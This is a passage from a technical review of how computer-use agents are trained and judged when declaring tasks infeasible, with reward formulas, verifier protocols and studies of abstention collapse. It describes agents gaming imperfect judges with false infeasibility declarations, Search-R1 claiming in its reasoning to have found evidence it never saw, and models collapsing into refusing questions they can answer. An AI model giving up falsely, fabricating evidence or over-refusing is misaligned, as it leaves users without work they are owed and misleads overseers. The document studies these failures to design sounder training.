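*CUA-GYM* and *PhoneWorld* do not describe a reward for declaring a task infeasible, and neither does *OpenComputer*, another recent system for generating desktop tasks. *EvoCUA* trains its agent to declare failure but does not describe any requirement that the agent search first. These papers' methods for finding faulty checkers could still help someone write a checker for declarations.

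Wang and colleagues use two AI agents. A generator writes one script that sets up the task and another that produces the finished result, each on its own virtual machine. A discriminator then writes the checker. It can read the task and inspect both machines but can't see the generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues hide the scripts because an agent that writes both the scripts and the checker tends to produce a checker that retraces how it built the result instead of testing whether the task is complete.

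A checker is accepted only if both scripts run, the finished state scores 1, and the untouched starting state scores 0. The two agents get up to five rounds to meet these conditions. An automatic scan also rejects shortcuts, such as awarding points because a file exists or returning a success score without inspecting the environment. OSWorld's rule for infeasible tasks would probably fail that scan, since it returns 1 after looking only at the GUI agent's last action.

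Next, several language models voted on each task, which removed about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, which removed another 1,278 and left 32,112.

This process excludes infeasible tasks almost by design. The prompt for writing tasks lists infeasible requests among its examples of bad instructions. The acceptance test would also reject them, because a correct declaration should leave the user's data as it was at the start, and a checker that reads only the final state can't give the same state both 0 and 1. The agent can end an attempt by reporting success or failure, but its report doesn't affect the reward.

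The larger of the two trained agents improved from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. The published results don't report infeasible tasks separately, so it's unclear whether training without a reward for declarations made the agent better or worse at those tasks.

A developer could adapt the acceptance test by using recorded attempts in place of states. For the Thunderbird task, the FAIL declared after a search must score 1, and the immediate and aimless ones must score 0. The developer would also do well to withhold the list of removed functions from whoever chooses the required screens, because someone who knows that an entry was deleted from a particular menu might require a visit to that menu and reject an equally good search by another route.

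In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for errors in their checkers after writing them. They have a strong agent attempt some fairly easy tasks, then compare the checker's verdict on each requirement with that of a language model that has inspected the attempt. If the checker appears to be wrong, the system may revise the checker but not the task or the recorded attempt. They found checker errors in 76 of 450 trial runs and repaired 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the checkers' agreement with human reviewers rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The method can miss errors that the language model shares with the checker.

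One of the errors they repaired shows how a faulty checker could hide a counterexample. An agent had correctly tagged three images in the photo program darktable, but the checker looked for the list of tags in the wrong database. The query failed, and the checker treated the failure as proof that the tags did not exist. If a developer used a completion checker with this fault to test an infeasible label, no attempt could count as a success, and the label would seem correct. Replaying a successful run on the feasible version of the task would expose the fault.

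Wei and colleagues' reward is the fraction of checks that pass, and some checks can pass before the agent does anything. Of the nine representative checks they list for a task in the music program MuseScore, two are that the original file still exists and that the music still has four measures in 4/4 time. If those nine were the full set, an agent that quit immediately would earn 0.22, while one that tried and damaged the file could earn less. Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring the starting state to score 0.

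In *EvoCUA*, one model writes the task and its checker, runs the code in a test environment, and revises it until it works. A reference agent then attempts the task. The researchers compare the checker's pass rate with that of a separate reward model, and people inspect tasks on which the two rates differ widely. *EvoCUA* does not explain how the researchers label infeasible tasks or confirm that those tasks are impossible.

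*EvoCUA* also uses training examples in which the agent points to visible evidence of success or failure before it ends a task. This is close to requiring a reason, but a general-purpose model writes the reasoning after the attempt, with access to its outcome. The examples therefore show the agent what a justification looks like, but not that the evidence led to the decision.

A later step in *EvoCUA* could undo the benefit of an evidence requirement. To remove noise from successful attempts at infeasible tasks, *EvoCUA* deletes all the intermediate actions and keeps only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. An agent trained on the cleaned example would see no search to imitate, even if the original agent had searched every relevant menu. This might teach it to declare failure immediately, although *EvoCUA* does not report how many steps its agent takes before doing so. To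 teach the agent to search, a trainer could delete only the irrelevant actions and keep those that led to the required screens.

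## How a judge can test an infeasibility claim

A programmatic checker can require evidence for an infeasibility claim only if a developer has recorded in advance which screens matter and what they contain. Many training tasks have no such record, so a judge has to decide from the screenshots and actions whether the agent was right to stop.

### What the agent may tell the judge

Yang and colleagues, who hid the agent's written responses from their judge, measured what difference this made on rollouts that they had labeled by hand. They then trained an agent with each version of the judge and tested it on OSWorld's tasks for Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC:

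| What the judge received | Precision | Recall | Failures passed per 100 real successes (derived) | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

Precision is the share of rollouts passed by the judge that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful rollouts that the judge passed. When the judge saw the agent's responses, it recognized more successes, but it also passed almost as many failures as there were successes. The agent trained on those rewards did worst. Yang and colleagues conclude that passing a failure harms training more than rejecting a success does, although the trained agents' scores differ by only about three points.

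But an infeasibility claim is something the agent writes. Issuing FAIL changes nothing on the screen, so a judge that sees only screenshots can't distinguish a declaration from an attempt that ran out of steps. Yang and colleagues' prompt makes this worse. Its worked example gives a score of 0 to an attempt to back up some emails because no screenshot shows the emails being saved, and a correct declaration never comes with that kind of proof.

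Judges that work from video have the same limitation. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that receives only the instruction and one frame per step, and it reached 84.7% accuracy. Their training data include 23,000 rollouts labeled by OSWorld's rules. On infeasible tasks, those rules depend on a FAIL action that the frames don't show, so two rollouts of the same task could look identical but have opposite labels.

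Hiding the agent's words from the judge may matter less when the agent is strong. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a judge like Yang and colleagues' and added the agent's actions and text to its input. The judge's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.7% on rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 86.7% to 85.3% on rollouts by the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning. This is weak evidence, because each difference is only four or five tasks out of 361.

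A developer can give the judge the agent's claim without the agent's argument for it. The agent would fill in a short form with a cause from a fixed list, the name of the missing item, and the steps where it looked for that item. For the Thunderbird request, the judge would receive "missing option, unified folder view, step 4" and the screenshot from step 4, but no paragraph about how thoroughly the agent had searched. The agent couldn't change the screenshot, though it could still point to an unhelpful one.

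Even a bare claim might sway the judge. A stricter design would hide the agent's answer and ask the judge a neutral question, such as whether this copy of Thunderbird has a built-in view that combines all inboxes. Code would then compare the judge's answer with the agent's.

In a third approach, Cui and colleagues use a language model to condense the agent's text into a log of what was on the screen and what the agent did, leaving out its plans and opinions. Without this step, their judge's accuracy on UI-TARS rollouts fell from 85.0% to 82.8%. When an agent declares a task infeasible, the judge should also check any statement that something is missing against the screenshots, because a statement like "the menu has no unified view" counts as an observation and would stay in the log even if it were false.

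### Why absence is harder to judge than completion

To confirm that a task is complete, a judge may need little more than the last screenshot, such as one that shows mail from all three accounts in Thunderbird's Unified view. But no single screenshot can show that a feature is missing, because the feature might be in a menu that the agent never opened. The judge has to work out where the agent should have looked, and then check whether it looked there.

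*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, the Universal Verifier, that accepts an agent's report that something doesn't exist if no relevant page shows the item and the item is not commonly known to exist. For example, an agent that finds no booking form anywhere on a site may report that the site has no online booking. If the item is commonly known to exist and the agent didn't view everything it needed to, the judge treats the report as an omission and fails it. In one such case, an agent asked for the top hockey team in the Western Conference checked only one of the conference's two divisions.

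The rule depends on the judge's knowledge of the software. A judge unfamiliar with Thunderbird's unified inbox might accept a false declaration after a modest search. A judge familiar with the feature might reject a true declaration in the modified copy of Thunderbird described earlier, where the developer has removed it, on the assumption that the agent missed something. The judge's instructions should therefore give the screenshots priority over general knowledge, just as Rosset and colleagues' instructions give them priority over the agent's claims when the two disagree.

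The judge also has to see the part of the rollout in which the agent searched. To fit the judge's input limit, Cui and colleagues gave their screenshot-based judges only the last 15 steps of rollouts that could run to 50. If an agent opened the right menu on step 10 and gave up on step 40, the judge would not see that search.

The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement of the task and keeps the most relevant few for each. Once it has a highly relevant screenshot, it discards weaker ones from earlier in the rollout. This makes sense for judging whether a task was completed, since the later image usually shows the current state. When the agent declares a task infeasible, however, the discarded images may be the only record of the other places where it looked, so a developer should turn off this discarding step for those cases.

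### Scoring the search with a rubric

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric, a list of requirements with points attached, from the instruction alone. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the rollout, and it tended to choose requirements that matched what the agent had done. A judge of infeasibility claims could easily make the same mistake. If the rollout shows that the agent opened two menus, the judge may accept two menus as a sufficient search. It should list the likely places to look before it receives the rollout.

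The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first using only the agent's text and actions, and again with the screenshots added. If a claim looks sound in the first pass but the screenshots don't support it, the agent probably fabricated it.

The judge produces an outcome label, which records whether the user got what they asked for, and a process score, which records how well the agent worked given what was possible. If a login wall stops an agent and the agent clearly reports it, the outcome is a failure, but the agent can still get a full process score. Rosset and colleagues treat a discontinued product or an unavailable service as outside the agent's control. Giving up after a single failed attempt counts against the agent.

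A trainer who rewarded only the outcome would therefore give nothing for many correct declarations, while the process score can reward the agent for stopping when it should. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the process score in roughly this way. The tasks it generates for live websites vary in feasibility, among other things, and it keeps a rollout for supervised fine-tuning only if the process score is at least 0.8. A rollout that reaches a dead end and reports it well can presumably pass this test. Every rollout must also pass a separate efficiency check, which could count against a long search before a declaration.

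Unfortunately, the process score is also the less reliable of the two. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on two sets of web rollouts:

| | Outcome, in-house set (140) | Outcome, external set (106) | Process, in-house set | Process, external set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted | 1% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| Successes rejected | 32% | 31% | 24% | 29% |

Two older judges accepted 22% and 45% of outcome failures on the in-house set. Human reviewers agreed with one another less about process than about outcome. Rosset and colleagues do not report separate error rates for claims that something doesn't exist, so we can't tell from these figures how well the rule about absence works.

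The method is also expensive. A rollout with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, though many of them ran in parallel.

### Judges that search for themselves

Some judges can act in the environment that the agent leaves behind. Cui and colleagues' judge, VAGEN, works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. It starts with the last screenshot and the condensed log. If it needs more, it requests earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it runs commands or operates the interface itself.

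In one case, an agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It clicked the switch, the panel closed, and it reported success. No screenshot showed whether the click had worked. VAGEN opened the panel, found the switch still off, and confirmed this with several commands.

On OSWorld-Verified rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that saw recent screenshots and the full action history. In a separate comparison against OSWorld's own checkers, VAGEN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% when it could not act in the environment. Training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with VAGEN's rewards raised the model's score on the benchmark from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than training with the next best judge.

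The test probably included infeasible tasks, because Cui and colleagues removed only the tasks that need Google Drive, but they don't report results for infeasible tasks separately. An accuracy of 92.9% on 361 tasks means about 26 mistakes. If about 30 tasks were infeasible, VAGEN could have misjudged most of them and still reached that accuracy. This is plausible because its instructions are to judge whether the agent fully achieved the objective, and they include no rule for impossible requests.

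Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, a different group from the one behind *CUA-GYM*, divide the work between two models. The Judge writes three to five requirements and marks each as met, violated or uncertain. A second model, the Probe, looks for evidence on the uncertain ones in up to two rounds of 15 steps each. Only the Judge learns. It begins by imitating a larger model's verdicts and then trains by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

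| Judge's verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

On 414 OSWorld rollouts, the trained Judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's checkers 82.0% of the time with the Probe and 74.1% without it. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tests, the Judge scored 74.1%, while GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its prompt scored 68.7% and used about twice as many Probe tokens. When the Judge supplied the rewards for training another agent, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. Wang and colleagues don't report results for infeasible tasks separately in *VeriCUA* either. The Judge's prompt lets an agent answer a request for information by stating that the information is unavailable, but it has no similar rule for a request to change a setting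 that doesn't exist.

The Judge's reward would also need to change for it to handle infeasibility declarations well. Even if the Probe always led to the right verdict, a Judge that was more than 82% sure from the screenshots would get more reward by not using it. When scoring the other agent's rollouts, the trained Judge called the Probe in only about one case in 23. For declarations, the missing evidence is nearly always off-screen, so a developer should run the Probe every time, or at least on a random sample. The penalty for an unresolved verdict is also a problem, because "not found, but not ruled out" is often the accurate answer.

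Cui and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that GUI tasks are easier to verify than to perform. Buying a book takes many steps, for example, but a judge only has to open the order page to check the purchase. This advantage mostly disappears when an agent correctly declares a task infeasible, because the judge has to repeat the whole search to confirm that a feature is missing. A false declaration is easier to expose, since the judge only has to find the feature once. The judge is therefore most useful when it tries to prove the agent wrong by searching for the feature itself.

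A failed search by the judge is still weak evidence that a task is infeasible. In one *VeriCUA* check, the Probe had to find a Presenter Console setting in a presentation program. It found the setting in two steps when the Judge named the menu to look in, but failed to find it in nine steps when given only the condition to check. A judge that treated the failed search as confirmation would have accepted an agent's false claim that the setting didn't exist.

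### How judge errors change the break-even point

Suppose a judge accepts false declarations at rate *a* and true ones at rate *r*. As before, *f* is the infeasible share and *s* is the agent's success rate on feasible tasks. Declaring at once earns *fr* + (1 − *f*)*a* on average. If the judge scores ordinary attempts perfectly, trying earns (1 − *f*)*s*, so declaring pays more when

$$s < a + \frac{rf}{1-f}$$

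With *f* = 0.10, *a* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.90, the threshold is 0.30, compared with 0.11 for a perfect judge. An agent that completes a quarter of its feasible tasks therefore earns more by trying under the perfect judge, but more by giving up under the imperfect one.

The threshold rises one for one with the rate at which the judge accepts false declarations. These figures assume that it accepts 90% of true ones:

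| Infeasible share | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.20 | *a* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Leaving infeasible tasks out of training doesn't remove the problem, as the first row shows. If the judge can accept declarations at all, an agent with a low enough success rate can profit from the judge's mistakes. Rejecting more true declarations lowers the threshold much less. At an infeasible share of 10%, lowering *r* from 0.90 to 0.50 reduces it by only 0.04. A developer who has to choose between a strict judge and a lenient one should prefer the strict one.

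Judge errors also allow tasks that the agent never completes to affect the group-relative update, which they would not do under a perfect judge. If three of eight failed rollouts are false declarations and the judge accepts each with probability 0.20, the judge has a 49% chance of accepting at least one. When it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The three declarations then have a combined advantage of +1.89, so the update makes false declarations more likely on a task that the agent could have learned to do.

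Asking the judge several times doesn't help if it keeps making the same mistake. A judge that has no knowledge of a menu option, for example, will probably be wrong about it in every vote. The judge that Yang and colleagues used passed 61.7% of real successes when asked once. If its four votes had been independent, each with a 61.7% chance of passing any given success, it would have passed only 14% of successes unanimously. It passed 51.1%, so it must have given the same verdict each time on most rollouts.

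Real judges make errors on ordinary attempts too. Let *c* be the rate at which the judge accepts real completions, and let *b* be the rate at which it accepts failed attempts, including those on infeasible tasks. Provided that *c* is greater than *b*, declaring pays more when

$$s < \frac{a + \dfrac{rf - b}{1-f}}{c-b}$$

Rosset and colleagues' judge accepted 68% of successful outcomes and 1% of failures on their in-house set. If a judge had those rates for completions and the earlier rates for infeasibility declarations, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.43, because successful attempts would often go unrewarded.

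If the judge is equally accurate on declarations and completions (*a* = *b* and *r* = *c*), the formula reduces to *f*/(1 − *f*), the threshold for a perfect judge. The choice between declaring and trying shifts only when the judge's accuracy differs between the two, which a single accuracy figure for all rollouts can't show.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct for judge errors by adjusting the reward. They measure how often the judge wrongly accepts a failure (*e*<sub>−</sub>) and wrongly rejects a success (*e*<sub>+</sub>) on a set of labeled tasks. They then replace the judge's verdict *v*, which is 1 or 0, with

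$$\hat{R} = \frac{v - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

If the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. On average, a real failure then gets 0 (0.20 × 1.14 − 0.80 × 0.29) and a real success gets 1. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many rollouts.

They trained agents for macOS, Windows and Linux with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. With a separate model for each system, the results were:

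| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction helped on all three, though by only 1.4 points on OSWorld. The agents could click, type, scroll and drag but couldn't declare a task infeasible, so the experiment didn't test the correction on such declarations.

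A trainer who uses group-relative updates would gain nothing from copying this method directly. The method applies the same pair of error rates to every rollout, so its correction only scales and shifts the rewards, and normalizing within each group cancels both changes. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts of the same task this way.

Separate error rates for declarations and completions change the comparison within a group. The log shows how each rollout ended, so the trainer can apply the matching correction. For declarations, the corrected reward is (*v* − *a*)/(*r* − *a*), which averages 0 for false declarations and 1 for true ones. If the trainer corrects completions in the same way, this restores the threshold that a perfect judge would give. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still distorts these averages, so the correction works best with a variant such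 as Dr. GRPO, which skips that step.

Pooling attempts and infeasibility declarations to estimate the judge's error rates would hide how often it accepts false declarations. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and 20% of false declarations, and wrongly rejects 30% of completions and 10% of true declarations. If declarations make up a tenth of the labeled failures and a tenth of the labeled successes, the pooled error rates are 6.5% and 28%. After the reward is corrected with those rates, a false declaration would still receive 0.21 on average, while a failed attempt would receive slightly less than 0.

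The estimates also have to be accurate and recent. If a judge accepts 20 of 100 false declarations in a test, the true rate could be as high as 29%. A correction based on 20% would then leave false declarations with an average reward of 0.13. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that error rates can vary by task type and shift as the agent improves. Error rates for infeasibility declarations are especially likely to shift, because training favors the kinds of claims the judge tends to accept. The judge probably also accepts a larger share of false declarations about obscure features than about familiar ones, so a correction based on one average rate would be too small for the tasks where agents are most likely to give up.

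A developer can estimate *a* and *r* from paired tasks, whose feasible and infeasible versions provide the labels. The developer collects infeasibility declarations on both versions of each task and has the judge score them with the labels hidden. The estimate of *a* is the share of declarations the judge accepts on feasible versions, and the estimate of *r* is the share it accepts on infeasible versions, counting only declarations made after a proper search.

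### A short judge protocol

This procedure combines the methods above. It still needs testing in a training run.

1. Have the agent declare through a fixed form that gives the cause, the missing item and the steps on which it looked. Hide the rest of its writing from the judge.
2. Before showing the judge the rollout, have it list the places where the item could be and any other way to satisfy the request. For the Thunderbird task, the list would include the folder views and the account settings, and also a saved search unless the instruction rules that out.
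3. Show the judge every screenshot that might match a place on the list. Reject the declaration if the agent skipped a likely place, even if the task is infeasible.
4. Send a second model into the final environment to look for the item, beginning with the places that the agent skipped. If it finds the item and the item would satisfy the request, reject the declaration and have a person check any infeasible label on the task.
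5. Allow the judge to return "unresolved", and leave those rollouts out of the update. Track how many there are, since an agent could drift towards claims that nobody can settle.
6. Estimate *a* and *r* on paired tasks before training and again at regular checkpoints, with separate figures for easy and hard tasks.
7. Put those rates into the break-even formula. Where the agent's success rate is below the threshold, stop rewarding declarations on the judge's word alone and require a programmatic checker or a human review.

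## Abstention collapse in language-model training and how far the parallel goes

Published GUI training reports don't include a false-declaration rate, but researchers have measured a similar failure, called abstention collapse, in language models that answer questions. When training rewards a model more for abstaining than for answering wrongly, the model can drift towards refusing questions it is able to answer.

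### A penalty for wrong answers

If a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it has no reason to admit that it doesn't know, because a guess might be right. A common remedy is to give +1 for a correct answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer is correct with probability *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L$$

This is positive, and answering therefore beats abstaining, when

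$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 1, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. With *L* = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, and with *L* = 9 it is 90%.

A model that maximized its reward using the true *p* for every question would follow this threshold. But *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some conditions, training by small gradient steps leads a model to refuse almost every question, including those it would nearly always answer correctly.

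### How the collapse happens

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(*v*), where *v* is a number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The collapse can begin only if answering every question loses reward on average. In one simulation, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 20% chance for each hard one. With *L* = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, but answering a hard one earns −3.4. A model that answers everything averages about −1.5 per question.

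Training therefore lowers the model's chance of answering the hard questions. But the model computes *v* for all questions from the same internal features, so a change that makes it refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones. If it computed *v* independently for each question, it would settle close to the rational threshold.

Two forces should bring the easy answers back. One is the reward the model gives up by refusing them. The other is the KL anchor, a penalty that many trainers add to keep a model's behavior close to what it was before training. For a single question, the combined push on *v* is

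$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+L)p - L - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and β is the strength of the anchor. The bracket contains both forces, and the factor in front multiplies them equally. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, the reward for an easy answer and the pull towards its old behavior fade together.

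The anchor also penalizes total refusal only slightly. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the penalty for refusing everything is 2.1β. At a typical β of 0.01, that is about 0.02, while refusing everything in the example above increases the reward by about 1.3. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way as the anchor. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would prevent the collapse, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

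Meanwhile, the average reward rises from its negative starting value towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A trainer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while coverage, the share of questions the model answers, fell to almost nothing. The model can eventually recover, but the theory predicts that this may take an extremely long time.

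### Experiments on two language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of factual questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose reward. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three seeds. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing its knowledge.

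As a control, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the reward signal from the hard questions switched off and nothing else changed. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds, so the refusals in the original training had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones.

Another run trained Qwen2.5-7B, with a single seed. Before training, when given the option to refuse, the model answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, so stopping at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused nearly everything. The median recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the recovery was incomplete, and the mean probability ended at only 0.65.

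### How group normalization erases the penalty

The full-model runs did not divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group. GRPO does, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain. The answering rollout's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. The −2.65 is the same whether *L* is 1, 4.5 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same proportion.

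When answers are rare, less than about one per group, the penalty is effectively 1 whatever value the designer chose, so the threshold for answering falls to 50%. With *L* = 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions it has a 50–82% chance of getting right, even though the designer wanted it to abstain on them. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and in experiments that trained a small gate on top of a frozen language model.

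Dynamic sampling, which drops groups with identical rewards, doesn't fix the collapse either. The collapse takes fewer training steps but the same number of rollouts.

### When a three-valued reward works

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule with *L* = 1 and found no runaway refusal. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents answered 43.5% of questions wrongly before training. After training, it answered 19.4% wrongly, abstained on 24.0%, and answered a larger share correctly than before. The abstention rate rose fairly smoothly with the abstention reward, from 15.4% at −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5.

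But Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the same three-valued reward often caused what they call an "abstention trap". With a batch size of 64, their model quickly began abstaining on 100% of questions from NaturalQuestions, another factual question set, and stopped learning.

Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost reward on the *TruthRL* training data. The published results of both papers allow a rough check. With *L* = 1, answering loses on average if fewer than half of the attempted answers are correct:

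| Model and test | Attempts correct before training (derived) | Abstention after training | Change in questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% | +1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 41% | 54% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 66% | −5.7 |
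| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 34% | 83% | −11.1 |

The CRAG rows come from Wei and colleagues and the others from Gao and colleagues. The number of correct answers rose only where more than half of the initial attempts were correct. This fits the theory but isn't conclusive, because a perfectly rational model would also abstain more on harder questions and lose some lucky guesses, and because these are test results, while the theory's condition concerns the training data.

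Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, any reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer gives every abstention a positive advantage. Early in training, these groups outnumbered the other groups that influence abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it learned which questions it could answer.

The remedy gives an abstention +1 if no rollout in the group is correct and −1 if any is. The first stage applies this reward to only half of the data and uses a plain binary reward on the rest, which protects exploration. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7% of NaturalQuestions correctly and abstained on 40.6%. When the first stage used the binary reward on all the data, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not bring abstention back because there were no abstentions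 left to reinforce.

### Agents that never earned a reward for "unknown"

Search-R1 illustrates a possible effect of the opposite incentive. This 7-billion-parameter model learned to use a search engine with a reward only for matching the correct answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from its search index the passages needed to answer 557 questions, and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable.

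Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of episodes and gave wrong answers in about 94%. It searched more often after these messages, but in 72% of the wrong episodes it claimed in its reasoning to have found something it had never seen. Even when the message suggested answering "unknown", it abstained in only 4–5% of episodes. Qwen3-8B, used as released, abstained in more than 90% of episodes after the simpler message.

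These two models differ in more than their reward. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it trained to search with a reward for correctness. On 80 questions, the rate of "I don't know" answers fell from about 19% to 4% with training, while accuracy rose from 41% to 51%. This training resembles that of a GUI agent that sees only feasible tasks and is never rewarded for issuing FAIL.

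### The closest experiment to the GUI rule

Search agents resemble GUI agents more than ordinary question-answering models do, because they act over several steps and can look for evidence. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A wrong answer earned 0, as a failed attempt does under the binary GUI rule.

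In one set of runs, they mixed in questions that had no answer, where refusing is presumably what earned the reward. They either trained the model from scratch or first had it imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The test questions came from ordinary benchmarks:

| Unanswerable share in training | From scratch: refused | From scratch: correct | After imitation: refused | After imitation: correct |
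|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

For an agent that can't tell which questions are unanswerable, the GUI break-even formula gives thresholds of 11%, 25% and 43% for the last three rows. The agent trained from scratch reached 47% only after training, so it may well have started below the 43% threshold. That would explain why a 30% share of unanswerable questions was so harmful.

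The agent that began by imitation may have avoided collapse because it was more skilled, or because it had learned from successful searches and seldom refused, which left refusals little chance to earn a reward. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If skill protected the agent, a skilled GUI agent could train safely on tasks of which 30% are infeasible. But if it was protected by how rarely it refused, a GUI agent trained the same way might also fail to learn to declare infeasible tasks correctly.

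In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues gave a small fixed reward for refusing any question. A refusal reward of 0.05 led the agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. To maximize expected reward, it should have refused only questions it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

Group normalization probably explains much of the abstention collapse. Training used groups of 16 rollouts. If one rollout refuses and the other 15 are wrong, the refusal's normalized reward is +3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The refusal's low raw reward of 0.05 matters only when the group also contains a correct answer, and early in training many groups may have none.

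### Adjusting the reward to the question

Several methods are designed to keep useful abstention without the collapse. Before abstention training, Zhang and colleagues measure how often the model answers each question correctly. They then give refusals a larger reward on questions where that rate is low, and lower the reward if refusals become more common than expected. With their recommended setting, the agent first trained by imitation refused 19.2% of questions and answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 1.2% and 55.2% when refusals earned nothing.

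Liu and colleagues control the timing of the reward as well. In BAPO, "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if no rollout in the group is correct. Early in training even this reward is off, and it comes on only if the share of such responses drops below 5%. Once accuracy on a validation set stops improving, the reward applies fully, except on questions where the rollouts still give many different answers. Removing parts of the method from a 3-billion-parameter search agent had these effects:

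| Training method | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the limits on timing and varied answers | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for any "I don't know" | 30.6% | 53.1% |

The limits therefore matter even when the agent earns nothing for abstaining on questions it sometimes solves. Liu and colleagues also checked the questions on which BAPO agents abstained. Agents of the same size trained only for correctness failed on about 75–77% of them, so a similar agent could answer about a quarter.

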